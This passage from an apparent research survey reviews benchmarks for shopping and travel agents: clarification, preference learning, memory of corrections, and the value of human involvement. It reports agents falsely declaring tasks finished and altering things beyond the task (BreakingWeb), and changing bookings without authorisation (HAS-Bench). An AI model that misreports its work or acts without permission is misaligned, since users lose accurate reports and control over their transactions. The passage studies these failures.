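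Matsnev's shopping prompts reveal even more about what is missing. In all three methods he tests, he tells the agent that it can request clarification when details are missing, and gives colour and size as examples, which are the kind of details he removed. His own method adds an instruction to "be meticulous" about anything left open. Some of its higher F1 may therefore come from this instruction and not from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. He could test this by giving the same instruction to the agents with a single confidence score.

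In ConflictGUI, the feasibility prompt alone raised GPT-5's rate of stopping for self-contradictions from 4.4% to 50.6%, with no loss on normal instructions. Huang and colleagues' result is useful because developers can use such prompts in real products, but it measures how an agent behaves when told to look for problems. An agent tested without the warning could seem far less able to notice the same mistake.

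*The simulated user always answers and always knows the answer.* A real shopper may be in a meeting, or may not know the size limit for cabin luggage. Suppose an agent buys the right suitcase 80% of the time when it gets an answer and 30% of the time when it has to guess. If the shopper gives a useful answer to only 70% of questions, success after asking falls to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. A wrong answer could be worse than none, because the agent would stop looking for the right one. Testers could cover these cases by making the simulated user sometimes reply late, say "I don't know" or give a mistaken answer that the agent could check on the page.

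In WebShop-Clarification, one request for clarification restores every missing detail, so an agent that couldn't tell whether the colour, size or material was missing would do as well as one that knew exactly what to ask. AM-Bench's estimates also treat any run in which the agent asked as if it had received the complete instruction. A real shopper who was asked "Can you tell me more?" might give the colour but not the size.

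HiL-Bench avoids this problem but can be too strict. If an agent asks "What colour and size would you like?", most people would answer both parts. Under HiL-Bench's rules, the agent would get at most one answer and would have to ask again. A fairer simulated user would answer everything the question clearly covers and leave out the rest.

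## Learning what the user wants during the task

A test that deletes a detail from a request assumes that the user still knows the detail. For example, the simulated shopper wants a black, cabin-size suitcase from the start, and the agent only has to ask. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, call this kind of shopper an *expert user* and argue that real shoppers often aren't expert users. Someone buying her first hiking boots can give her size and budget. But if she has never heard that tread depth affects which terrain she can walk on safely, she has no preference about tread, and the agent can't learn one by asking her.

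### Preferences people have to learn

In their user model, CoPref, the simulated shopper has a target product and a list of the features she currently has an opinion about. The list is short at first and grows as the agent tells her more. Features come in three kinds, which the researchers took from economics:

| Kind of feature | When she can state a preference | Example | What the agent should do |
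|---|---|---|---|
| Search | As soon as someone asks | Price, size | Ask |
| Experience | After seeing some products | Hard or soft suitcase | Show examples |
| Credence | After learning something technical | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain the difference |

The same feature can belong to different kinds for different people. A tailor could answer the fabric question at once.

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. Participants answered questions about ten features and could request examples or an explanation if they were unsure. All of them did so at least once, and 44% requested both. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. This is good evidence that people can't answer every question straight away, but weaker evidence that the examples helped them form a real preference.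 Any answer that wasn't blank counted, and some people might have written something if simply asked again.

The benchmark built on this model, CoShop, has 300 simulated users who shop for clothes, films or books. Each is based on a real person's history, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then. *Team accuracy* is the share of tasks in which she picks the target. The team can fail because the agent didn't find the target or because the user didn't recognise it. GPT-5.2 recommended the target in 65% of clothing tasks, but users picked it in only 56%.

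| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Average share of preferences formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received every preference at the start and 27.6% when it had to learn them during the task, so searching wasn't the main difficulty. Asking too little was only part of the problem, since GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could answer any question but 27.7% with users who had to learn about some features first.

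GPT-4.1 mini had the best average, although it is the smallest model in the table. It typically used all five turns and showed the most examples. GPT-5.2 ended the conversation after two turns in 37% of cases, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already made clear. None of the five models tested gave technical explanations unprompted, so users never formed preferences about credence features.

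The agents also described products too briefly. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Real shoppers might not benefit from such long descriptions, because a CoPref user forms a preference after a single mention and never forgets it, while a person given dozens of facts about a sweater would probably skim them.

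Giving agents the user's past ratings didn't help. Saracay and colleagues' results show losses, although they describe the gains as minimal. GPT-4.1 mini's average fell from 36% to 24%, and its users formed fewer preferences, perhaps because the model relied on the ratings and gave users less information.

A deeper limitation of CoShop is that the target never changes. A simulated user can discover that she wants deep treads, but she can't learn about treads and decide she would rather have different boots. Sorting features by purchase history also gives some strange results, such as making the author's name a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, though most real readers could name an author they like.

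### One request, four kinds of preference

*ACCORD* (2026) covers some of the changes that CoShop leaves out, in shopping and travel booking. In one task, a person who has switched to a plant-based diet wants protein powder for under $45. Her other preferences fall into four groups:

| Kind of preference | In this request | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | It must be gluten-free | Ask |
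| Soft | She would like it to be non-GMO, but can accept a product that isn't | Find out where she is flexible |
| Unachievable | She wants strawberry, which isn't available, and would settle for vanilla | Tell her and agree on an alternative |
| Triggered | She wants the 19-serving size, but only once the agent mentions it | Show her the details before buying |

The agent can learn the first kind by asking a question. For the second and third, the simulated user reveals her fallback only after the agent reports a problem. For the fourth, she will not answer a general question such as "What size would you like?", because she has no preference about a size until she encounters it.

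The scores below show how well the purchase or booking satisfied each kind of preference, from 0 to 1, in the tasks that agents completed:

| Preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Soft | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

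Claude was the strongest of the five models tested, but it satisfied every preference in only 25.7% of shopping tasks and 21.0% of travel tasks.

Scores for soft preferences are high partly because missing one still earns partial credit. In travel, that credit is between 0.3 and 0.7. If it averages 0.5, Claude's score of 0.93 means it met about 86% of soft preferences, roughly the same as its score for unstated ones.

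The large difference between shopping and travel on triggered preferences probably has a similar explanation. The shop has over a million products, while each travel booking has about 14 options. An agent that finds the right hotel for other reasons also satisfies the triggered preference, even if the user never mentioned it.

The low shopping scores for triggered preferences are less certain than they look. The 100 shopping tasks contain only about 35 such preferences. Checks also found that the simulated user revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the cases where it should have, so some agents may have shown it the right detail and got no response. The preferences can also be artificial, because the researchers created them from unusual product options. For example, few people would see a tub with 19 servings and realise that they want exactly 19. A more believable example in the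 paper is a traveller who remembers that she needs to check a bag when she sees a fare that includes one. People in the recorded sessions likewise noticed some of their preferences only when they saw what the agent was doing.

The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agent state before each step whether it was unsure about the user's preferences and, if so, speak to the user. Claude's overall shopping score barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.715. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, asked so much that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. Such a prompt is also a poor fit for triggered preferences. The traveller can't tell the agent that she wants the fare with a checked bag until she sees that fare, however often the agent asks what else matters.

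### Tracing a missed requirement to its source

A low score on these benchmarks doesn't show whether the agent ignored the request, overlooked something in the user's profile or failed to ask. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) makes the cause easier to identify by dividing each shopper's requirements among three sources. Its 662 tasks are based on real Amazon products and have about ten requirements each. Agents search and read reviews through software tools instead of a browser.

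In one task, the shopper requests a wireless charger that folds and works whether the phone is upright or lying down. According to her profile, it should also be black and suit smartphones. The agent learns that she wants USB and an average rating of at least 3.5 stars only if it asks her. If it recommends a white charger, the failed requirement is labeled "profile".

An answer counts as correct if the agent recommends the intended product or another one that meets every requirement. These are the results for three of the seven models:

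| Model | Tasks correct | Requirements met: request | Profile | Answers | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 100% |

All seven models did worst on requirements not stated in the request. Almost all of them opened the profile, so Du and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble using the information, not finding it.

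Claude got the most tasks right but met fewer of the stated requirements than GPT-5.4, because it failed to finish about 15% of its runs. If all the requirements in those runs counted as unmet, Claude met about 95% of the stated requirements in the runs it finished. A developer who looked only at the score for stated requirements might try to improve how Claude reads requests, when the greater problem was running out of steps.

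The labels also can't show whether asking helped. Claude asked a question in at most a fifth of tasks but still met 68.6% of the requirements that it could learn only by asking. GPT-5.4 asked in every task and met 70.9%. The right charger often has USB and good reviews anyway, so an agent that identifies it from the request gets credit for those requirements without asking. When an agent misses one of these requirements, the developer has to read the log to find out whether it didn't ask or ignored the answer.

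The scripted shopper makes the test easy to repeat. If a question contains a word such as "rating" or "stars", it returns the prepared answer about ratings. Of 651 well-aimed questions that the researchers checked, only 3.7% failed to get the intended answer. However, the requests are somewhat unnatural. The charger request mentions a phone that runs "the 2-COIN operating system", an error copied from the product catalogue. An agent that sensibly asked what this meant would get no credit for the question.

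### What agents choose when nobody tells them

These benchmarks have a right answer for each user. Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, instead studied how an agent's choices change with what it knows about the user. They built copies of six websites, including a shop, a flight search and a restaurant guide, and gave four agents 14 tasks. Some instructions included a general value (such as frugality or tradition), some included a concrete preference (such as vegan food), and some included no information about the user.

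Both kinds of description changed what agents did. Agents given a general value usually worked out what it might mean on that site. For "universalism", which the researchers defined as concern for all people and for nature, they chose organic products. Agents given a concrete preference tended to go straight to the matching search or filter, such as one for discounts. Agents given the same value or preference also took more similar steps than agents given different ones, though the overlap was small (an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08).

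Agents sometimes stated what the user valued and then acted against it. When asked to buy headphones for a frugal user, they consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when similar pairs without a badge cost less. When asked to find a café for someone who valued tradition, some planned to look for a family-owned one but then filtered by star rating and took the first result. A clarifying question would not have helped in either case, because the user had already said what mattered.

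The badges also seem to have shortened the search. When GPT-4o had a value to follow, it averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, but the researchers found a similar effect after adjusting for the type of task.

When the instruction contained no value or preference, agents tended to choose cheap, highly rated items. All the milk they chose was in the cheapest 40% available, and the headphones were near the bottom of the price range. The shoes cost $44.26 on average, compared with $50.09 for all suitable pairs. Each of these figures is based on about four purchases at most, because the four agents produced 55 usable runs across 14 tasks. The models are also old (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Operator), and newer ones may behave differently.

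Still, an agent that doesn't ask about price may be applying a preference of its own. If the traveller would have paid $60 more for a nonstop flight, an agent that habitually chooses the cheapest option makes the same mistake on every trip. The benchmarks above wouldn't detect this habit in tasks where the cheap product was the right one.

### Learning from answers, rejected options and corrections

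An agent that works for the same person repeatedly can learn from what she says and does, but some of that evidence is much clearer than the rest.

A direct answer is the easiest to use, though the agent has to decide how widely it applies. "An aisle seat, please" might be about this flight or every flight. *MAESTRO* (2026), a system for conversational agents with graphical interfaces, stores each preference with a description, a strength and a list of the task stages where it applies. If a new statement conflicts with an old one, it updates the record.

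Rejected options are harder to interpret. Suppose the traveller turns down a $480 flight from Newark at 6 a.m. She may object to the price, the airport or the hour. If she then accepts a $520 flight from JFK at 6 a.m., she probably objected to the airport, since the new flight costs more and leaves at the same hour. If she instead accepts a $400 flight from JFK at noon, the agent learns almost nothing about which of the three mattered, because all three changed.

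For this reason, some systems store less than they could. *MAESTRO* records a preference when the user expresses one, but not when she only selects an option. *AgentClick* (2026), which lets people review the drafts and plans of agents run from a command line, stores an edit or deletion only if the user gives a reason. Asking "Was it the airport?" after a rejection takes more of the user's time, but a wrong guess about the reason could affect every later booking.

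Corrections are especially useful when the agent doesn't know it is wrong. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine them with questions in a method called PAHF:

1. The agent searches its stored notes about the user for any that bear on the request.
2. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks. It stores the answer before acting.
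3. It acts.
4. If the user objects to the result, a language model judges whether her comment contains something worth remembering. "Thank you" doesn't.
5. The model turns the comment into a short note. If a similar note exists, it rewrites that note. Otherwise it adds a new one.

Suppose the agent has stored a note that the traveller likes aisle seats. It books one on an overnight flight, and she replies that she wants a window when she plans to sleep. The agent should change the note to "aisle by day, window overnight". If step 5 just replaces "aisle" with "window", the agent will choose the wrong seat on her next daytime flight.

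Liang and colleagues tested the method with 20 simulated shoppers. For each request, the agent chose one of three products or none of them. It first learned a shopper's preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and retested it.

| Agent | Correct after first learning | Correct after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.8% | 27.0% |
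| Learns only from questions | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns only from corrections | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Guessing among four choices would give 25%, so the agent without memory had learned nothing. Corrections helped more than questions. Adding questions to corrections improved the scores by only about three points, but these tests came after learning had ended. Asking helps more at the beginning, when an agent that learns only from corrections has to make a wrong purchase before it learns anything.

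The researchers argue that an agent that only asks questions gets stuck when preferences change, because its old notes make it confident and it stops asking. Their test with household tasks supports this. The question-only agent fell from 54.1% to 35.7% after preferences changed, below the 44.8% of an agent with no memory. In the shopping test, all three agents with memory improved, including the question-only agent. A second round of learning might explain the improvement, so the shopping results are poor evidence of how much harm outdated notes do.

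Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how many mistakes the combined method makes under ideal conditions. The limit grows in proportion to K + γT/mᵏ, where K is the number of times the user's preferences change, T is the number of tasks, and γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous. The agent asks k questions in each ambiguous task, and each question has m possible answers that divide the possibilities evenly. With 100 tasks, 20 of them ambiguous, and two preference changes, asking one question with four answers gives 2 + 20/4 = 7. A second such question lowers this to 2 + 20/16 = 3.25. More questions can't remove the 2, because the agent doesn't ask about things it treats as known.

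The proof assumes that the user corrects the agent's first mistake after each change, but real users may not notice it. If a user has a 50% chance of noticing each wrong booking, the agent makes two mistakes on average before she corrects it. If the chance is only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected in Anthropic's coding study, the agent makes about seven.

### Following a correction after storing it

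An agent can have a user's preference in memory and still fail to follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 19 coding tasks based on corrections that real users had given their agents, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files. Six models followed 31.6% of the relevant preferences with no memory of the corrections and 42.5% with Mem0, a common memory system. Putting every rule directly in the prompt raised this to 55.0%. Including only the relevant rules did not help (54.0%), so irrelevant rules in the prompt weren't the main problem.

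When the researchers then gave each rule conditions for when it applies and a test for whether the agent followed it, compliance rose to 70.1%. Their full system, TellOnce, writes such rules itself. It identifies the correction, decides whether it should last and where it applies, compares it with existing rules and prepares a reliable check if possible. If a check later fails, the system can block the action or tell the agent to revise its work. The user's current instructions override any stored rule.

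TellOnce was also tested on travel planning with simulated users, who corrected the agent during 30 tasks and then stayed silent for 60 new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna broke 56.5% of the applicable preferences with no memory, 36.5% with the best competing method and 13.6% with TellOnce. Its score on the travel tasks stayed about the same. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, the agent broke 15.6% with the competing method and 12.6% with TellOnce. TellOnce's checks may therefore help less as models improve, at least in travel planning.

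A web agent could use such a check to compare the seat on the payment page with the traveller's stored preference before she pays. That would catch a mistake she might overlook while checking the price.

### Which preferences to collect, and when to check them again

Memory also changes which questions are worth asking. The value-of-information rule counts only an answer's benefit to the current task. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, add up the benefit over later tasks instead:

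value of asking = sum of the expected gains in future tasks − cost of asking

The penalty for asking includes the user's effort and the privacy risk of disclosing the answer. In one example, knowing a traveller's seat preference improves each flight booking by 0.05, and the penalty for asking is 0.15. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, because it would lose 0.10 each time. Over four bookings, the answer is worth 0.20, so asking once produces a net gain of 0.05.

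Across 20 tasks on a benchmark with simulated users, 34.4% of the preferences worth asking about were of this kind. The usual rule collected 5.1% of them, and the new method collected 80.3%. The benefit depended on asking selectively, because asking about every unknown preference gave a worse result than never asking. The agent had a complete list of the attributes that users might care about, so the test doesn't show whether it would ask about something unusual.

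The seat example assumes that the preference lasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance before each booking that the preference has changed, and that an outdated preference is worth nothing. The expected gain over four bookings then falls from 0.20 to about 0.12, so the question is no longer worth asking.

An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to check a preference again. It asks once the chance that the preference is out of date, multiplied by the loss from a mistake, exceeds the loss from interrupting the user. Suppose an interruption causes a loss of 1 and a preference has a 5% chance of changing each month. If a mistake causes a loss of 2, because the traveller can switch seats easily, the agent can rely on its note for a little over a year. If a mistake causes a loss of 30, it should check after the first month. Dating each note would make this possible, but the agent would also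 have to estimate how quickly each preference changes, since a food allergy lasts much longer than a preference for one airline.

Even a recent preference may need checking, because it may not fit the current task. A traveller who usually wants the cheapest fare may not want it when she is flying to a wedding or her employer is paying. If she corrects one of the agent's notes, the agent should also doubt related ones. If she has moved house, her usual airport, delivery address and preferred pharmacy may all be wrong. When a mistake would do little harm, the agent could state its assumption, such as "I've chosen an aisle seat, as usual", and let her object.

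### Do questions create the preferences they reveal?

The options an agent shows and the questions it asks may influence the user's answer, which all of these methods treat as information about what she wants. Saracay and colleagues build on the view of Fischhoff (1991) and of Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) that people often construct their preferences while making a choice. If so, an agent that explains tread depth to a new hiker is partly deciding what she will care about. A shop's own agent could choose to explain the features on which the shop's most profitable boots do well.

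Memory could make this worse. Suppose an agent that tends to choose cheap items shows the traveller three flights, all under $400 with a stop. She picks one, and the agent notes that she likes cheap flights with a stop. Next time it shows her similar flights, and her choices seem to confirm the note. A rule against storing mere selections, like the one in *MAESTRO*, prevents the agent from making that note.

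The objection doesn't justify avoiding questions altogether. An agent that asks nothing still chooses for her, perhaps by price or by whichever item has a badge, and the order of results on the airline's website also influences her. Some needs, such as a wheelchair user's need for an accessible room, hardly depend on how the agent asks or which hotels it shows first. The concern is greatest for tastes and for features she has just learned about, where she also most needs the agent's help.

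CoShop, *ACCORD* and EComAgentBench can't measure this influence because their designers fix what each simulated user wants before the conversation begins. To measure it, researchers would need to randomly show one group of real people mostly cheap flights and another mostly nonstop ones, then ask both groups what matters to them in a flight. If their answers differed, the display would have caused at least part of the preference. Asking again after the trip would show whether the preference lasted.

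An agent can reduce its influence on the traveller by asking what matters to her before it shows any flights. This works for price and date, but not for features she can judge only after seeing examples. For those, the best the agent can do is show widely different options and mention the drawbacks of each.

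## Measuring what human involvement adds

Researchers can measure whether a human improves results by running the same tasks with and without one. Suppose an agent books the right trip in 60 of 100 cases on its own and in 85 with our traveller's help. Her involvement added 25 percentage points. But if she would have booked the right trip in 90 cases by herself, they did worse together than she would have alone, and the agent is useful only if it saved her enough time. A test therefore has to measure her effort as well as the outcome, and ideally includes a third run in which she works without the agent.

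### Agent alone, person alone, and both together

An early web test with all three runs is *CowPilot*, from January 2025. Three of its authors worked through 27 WebArena tasks on five websites. The agent's next action appeared on the page for up to five seconds and then went ahead unless the person objected. These are the averages per task:

| | Success | Actions by the person | Actions by the agent |
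|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.48 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.14 | 6.36 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.00 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.15 | 4.77 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 0 |

When a person worked with GPT-4o, the person performed only 15.2% of the actions, and the pair had the highest success rate, 95%. A person working alone succeeded 89% of the time, so the pair's lead is small, about five runs in 81 if each author did every task. The authors, who were the participants, also knew the agent's weaknesses better than an ordinary user would.

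A large gain from human involvement may mean only that the agent needed a lot of help, which is why the third run, with a person and no agent, matters. Human involvement raised Llama's success rate by 77 points and GPT-4o's by 47, but a person working with Llama, the worse agent, succeeded less often than a person working alone.

Counting actions also understates the human's work. The person's actions fell from 9.93 to 1.14, but they still have to watch the agent's 6.36 actions in case one is wrong. At up to five seconds each, that adds up to about half a minute of watching, plus the time the model takes to choose each action.

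### What a takeover could add

Another way to estimate what a human adds is to test people on tasks that agents fail. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* with BreakingWeb, a set of 519 tasks on seven copies of sites such as Amazon, Gmail and Booking. Each task has a normal version and an obstructed one, in which the site might respond slowly, hide a button or show a false "Saved" message. The researchers call these changes "interventions", but no human steps in to help the agent. A task counts as passed only if the site's stored records are correct at the end.

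| | Normal site | Obstructed site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all 519 tasks | 72.1% | 44.5% |
| People, first attempt at 140 tasks | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| People, second attempt at the same 140 | 80.7% | 75.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the agents tested, scoring 44.5% against 75.0% for people. That 30.5-point gap isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the people had just practised the same task and the agent had not. On the people's first attempt, the gap was 21.9 points. The two figures also come from different sets of tasks, and agents built on newer models may do better.

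Yin and colleagues did not test a takeover, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the most it could add. Suppose Gemini handed over every obstructed task it was going to fail, and people completed 66.4% of those. The combined pass rate would be 44.5% + 0.664 × 55.5%, or about 81%. That is optimistic, since people probably struggle with some of the same tasks. They might also have to find and undo unwanted changes. In about a quarter of the failures that the researchers classified for Gemini, it had made the required changes but also altered something it should have left alone.

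The larger obstacle is that Gemini would hardly ever hand over to a human. It ended nearly all its obstructed runs by declaring the task finished, and 54% of those declarations were wrong. In one task, the agent submitted a return on the shopping site, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order. A rule that brings in a human when the agent reports being stuck would barely help Gemini. It would help Opus 4.7 more, because that model ended about a third of its runs without claiming success. If people completed two-thirds of those runs, its pass rate of 31.6% would rise by roughly 20 points.

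Asking for approval before submitting the return wouldn't have helped either, because submitting it was the right action. The agent needed to open the list of returns afterwards, the kind of limited check that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend before involving a human.

### Does more authority help more?

People can take part in a task in more ways than taking it over. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, compare several of them on 397 tasks in customer service (retail, telecoms and airlines), coding, research and bargaining. None of these is a test of browsing, but the airline tasks are close to our traveller's. The researchers use a scale of five levels for how much authority the human has:

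| Level | How the work is divided |
|---|---|
| A1, full automation | The agent works alone |
| A2, minimal input | The agent asks only at key points |
| A3, equal partnership | The agent and the human go back and forth |
| A4, agent-assisted | The human leads and can offer guidance unasked |
| A5, human-driven | The human stays in charge and the agent assists |

They also separate three channels for human input. *Clarification* supplies information the agent needs before it commits to something. *Feedback* corrects an existing plan or draft. *Control* determines whether an action goes ahead and who performs it, so it includes approval requests and takeovers.

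In one airline task, a customer wants to move to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. At A1, the agent kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. At A3, it asked about the cabin, confirmed the flights and got permission, and the booking was correct. A4 produced the same booking in 50% more turns, so the extra involvement made more work for the customer without improving the result.

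The main comparison covers five models at A1 and A3, with GPT-4.1 playing the human. Equal partnership raised the pass rate by 8.4 points on average, but the effect varied widely. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.2, apparently because it couldn't use the help. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the 30 research tasks at either level. It usually submitted its own proposal without drawing much on the human.

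In the service tasks, the customer holds facts the agent needs, so letting the two talk partly restores information that the test withheld from the agent working alone. Wu and colleagues accept this point and use only coding and research tasks when they compare higher levels of authority. But withheld customer details can't explain the overall improvement, because the average gains from A1 to A3 were larger in coding and research, at about 11 and 17 points. A better reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 both played the human and judged many of the results. The two models that gained most were GPT-4.1 itself and its smaller version, and they may have worked unusually well with a human played by GPT-4.1.

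Some results also got worse with human help. On coding tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 45 of 115 alone and 60 with the human. The published recovery rate, 34.3% of the tasks it had failed alone, equals 24 newly solved tasks, so it must have failed nine with help that it had solved alone. Each task ran once per setting, so chance could account for some of the changes in both directions.

The step from A3 to A4 tested a smaller change than its name implies. The simulated human volunteered one prepared piece of information at a fixed point but didn't lead the work and otherwise behaved much as before, though the agent was instructed to give such input high priority. GPT-4.1's pass rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. Across both domains, 27 tasks went from fail to pass and 13 from pass to fail. In research alone, eight were gained and seven lost. The researchers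 attribute the losses to input that came too early or distracted the agent. A traveller who mentions her seat preference while the agent is still comparing airports could cause the same problem.

The channel the human used also mattered. In tasks with a protected action, such as changing a booking, the agent never acted without permission when it had only the control channel. It avoided doing so in 51% of cases with only clarification and 54% with only feedback. Answering questions is a poor substitute for an approval step, which would make sense if a model treats any answer as permission.

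For other kinds of problem, clarification worked best when the human knew missing facts or unstated requirements, and feedback worked best when a draft needed checking or several people had to agree. The best single channel beat all three together in five of six kinds of problem, but this comparison favours the single channels because it picks the highest of three noisy scores. For protected actions, the difference between 100% and 97% is one task.

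### The gain from each question

A test can also measure how much each request for help achieved. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) separates the agent doing the work from a second model, Jarvis, which monitors the work from outside and decides when to involve the user. When Jarvis detects a decision that belongs to the user, it pauses the agent between two actions, cancels the pending action and asks the user a single question. It then passes the answer to the agent as guidance, and the agent continues.

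The benchmark has 20 tasks for a single agent and 10 projects shared by two or three. Most involve files and documents, such as choosing between tenders or reconciling a patient's medications. The need for judgment arises during the work, not from an obvious gap in the initial request. For example, an agent comparing tenders might find that the cheapest supplier can't deliver on time. A language model with a fixed profile plays the user.

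Each result gets a score from 0 to 100, and *attention efficiency* is the gain per request:

efficiency = (score with Jarvis − score without) / (100 × requests per task)

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 alone and 83.1 with Jarvis, which made 0.70 requests per task. Its efficiency is (83.1 − 59.0) / (100 × 0.70) = 0.34, so each request brought about 34 points. These are some of the single-agent results, all with GPT-5.6-Sol as Jarvis:

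| Agent doing the work | Alone | With Jarvis | Requests per task | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 83.1 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 51.6 | 76.3 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 58.1 | 77.7 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 67.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57.2 | 62.1 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.6-Sol gained only 4.9 points. Jarvis asked on its behalf somewhat less often, but that explains little of the difference, since each request added about 9 points instead of 34. Either the questions were worse or the agent made less use of the answers. GPT-5.6-Sol was both worker and Jarvis in this row, which may have reduced the gain if models are bad at spotting their own mistakes, but the evidence for that is mixed. Opus 4.8 gained just 11.4 points as its own Jarvis, but only slightly more, 13.3 and 12.3, with two other models in that role.

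Jarvis also failed to ask the user in many cases where it should have. It averaged 0.70 requests per task, or 14 requests over 20 tasks, so it asked nothing in at least six tasks. Every task was included in the benchmark because it contained a decision that needed the user, so each task without a request was a missed deferral.

Chen and Chen kept only tasks that one answer from the user could plausibly repair, so the 24-point gain is what a question can add when one is needed. The average gain would be smaller across ordinary requests, many of which need no question. Because the test included no requests of that kind, the scores also don't measure how often Jarvis would interrupt people unnecessarily.

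Efficiency can be a misleading guide to which system to use because it is a ratio of gain to requests. On the shared projects, with Opus 4.8 doing the work, DeepSeek V4-Pro as Jarvis gained 12.4 points from 0.30 requests per project, for an efficiency of 0.41. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 28.2 points from 1.00 request, for an efficiency of 0.28. DeepSeek was more efficient but gained nearly 16 fewer points. The value-of-information rule would instead subtract the burden of asking from the gain. If c is the burden of one request in points, GPT-5.6-Sol is the better choice when 28.2 − c is more than 12.4 − 0.3c. This is true when c is below about 23, and few people would give up 23 points out of 100 to avoid answering one question.

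### Scoring the question apart from the rescue

A good final result doesn't show that the agent asked well, because the user may have corrected a mistake. It is also hard to tell which questions were worth asking. In HiL-Bench, reviewers decided which gaps mattered, whereas *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates this by computer. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning problems, such as delivery routes and nurse rosters. An operator knows several facts missing from the agent's records, for instance that one van has to be back by 10:00. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan.

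Because these are optimisation problems, a solver can find the best plan under any set of facts. A plan's loss is 0 if it is optimal and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the proportion by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The *regret* of a fact is the loss that an agent can't rule out without knowing whether the fact is true, even if it chooses the safest plan:

regret = minimum over plans of the larger of (loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

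Suppose our traveller may have a meeting at 1 p.m. on the day she arrives, and the agent can book either of two flights:

| | No meeting | Meeting at 1 p.m. | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, lands at 2 p.m. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,200, lands at 11 a.m. | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The safest choice is the $1,200 flight, so the regret is 0.2. If the possible dinner were at 8 p.m., the regret would be zero, because the cheaper flight is best whether or not the dinner happens. The researchers deliberately include such facts, which they call *twins*. A twin sounds like a fact that matters but doesn't change the best plan, so an agent that asks about twins as often as facts that matter isn't reasoning about the plan.

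Regret doesn't always match what a person would think important. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. Not asking about the price therefore has zero regret, because the profit falls whether or not the agent asks.

Regret also doesn't account for how likely a fact is. If the traveller has a meeting on only 1% of her trips, an agent that always booked the cheaper flight would have an expected loss of 0.01. The value of information, which is the average loss an answer could prevent, is therefore also 0.01, while the regret is still 0.2. Regret suits a test in which every hidden fact is true, but an agent deciding whether to ask a real person also needs the probabilities.

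The researchers tested four models, with a language model as the operator. They scored each model's first plan, its final plan after up to two rejections, and the plan it made when given every fact at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Loss: first plan | Loss: all facts given | Loss: final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
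| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
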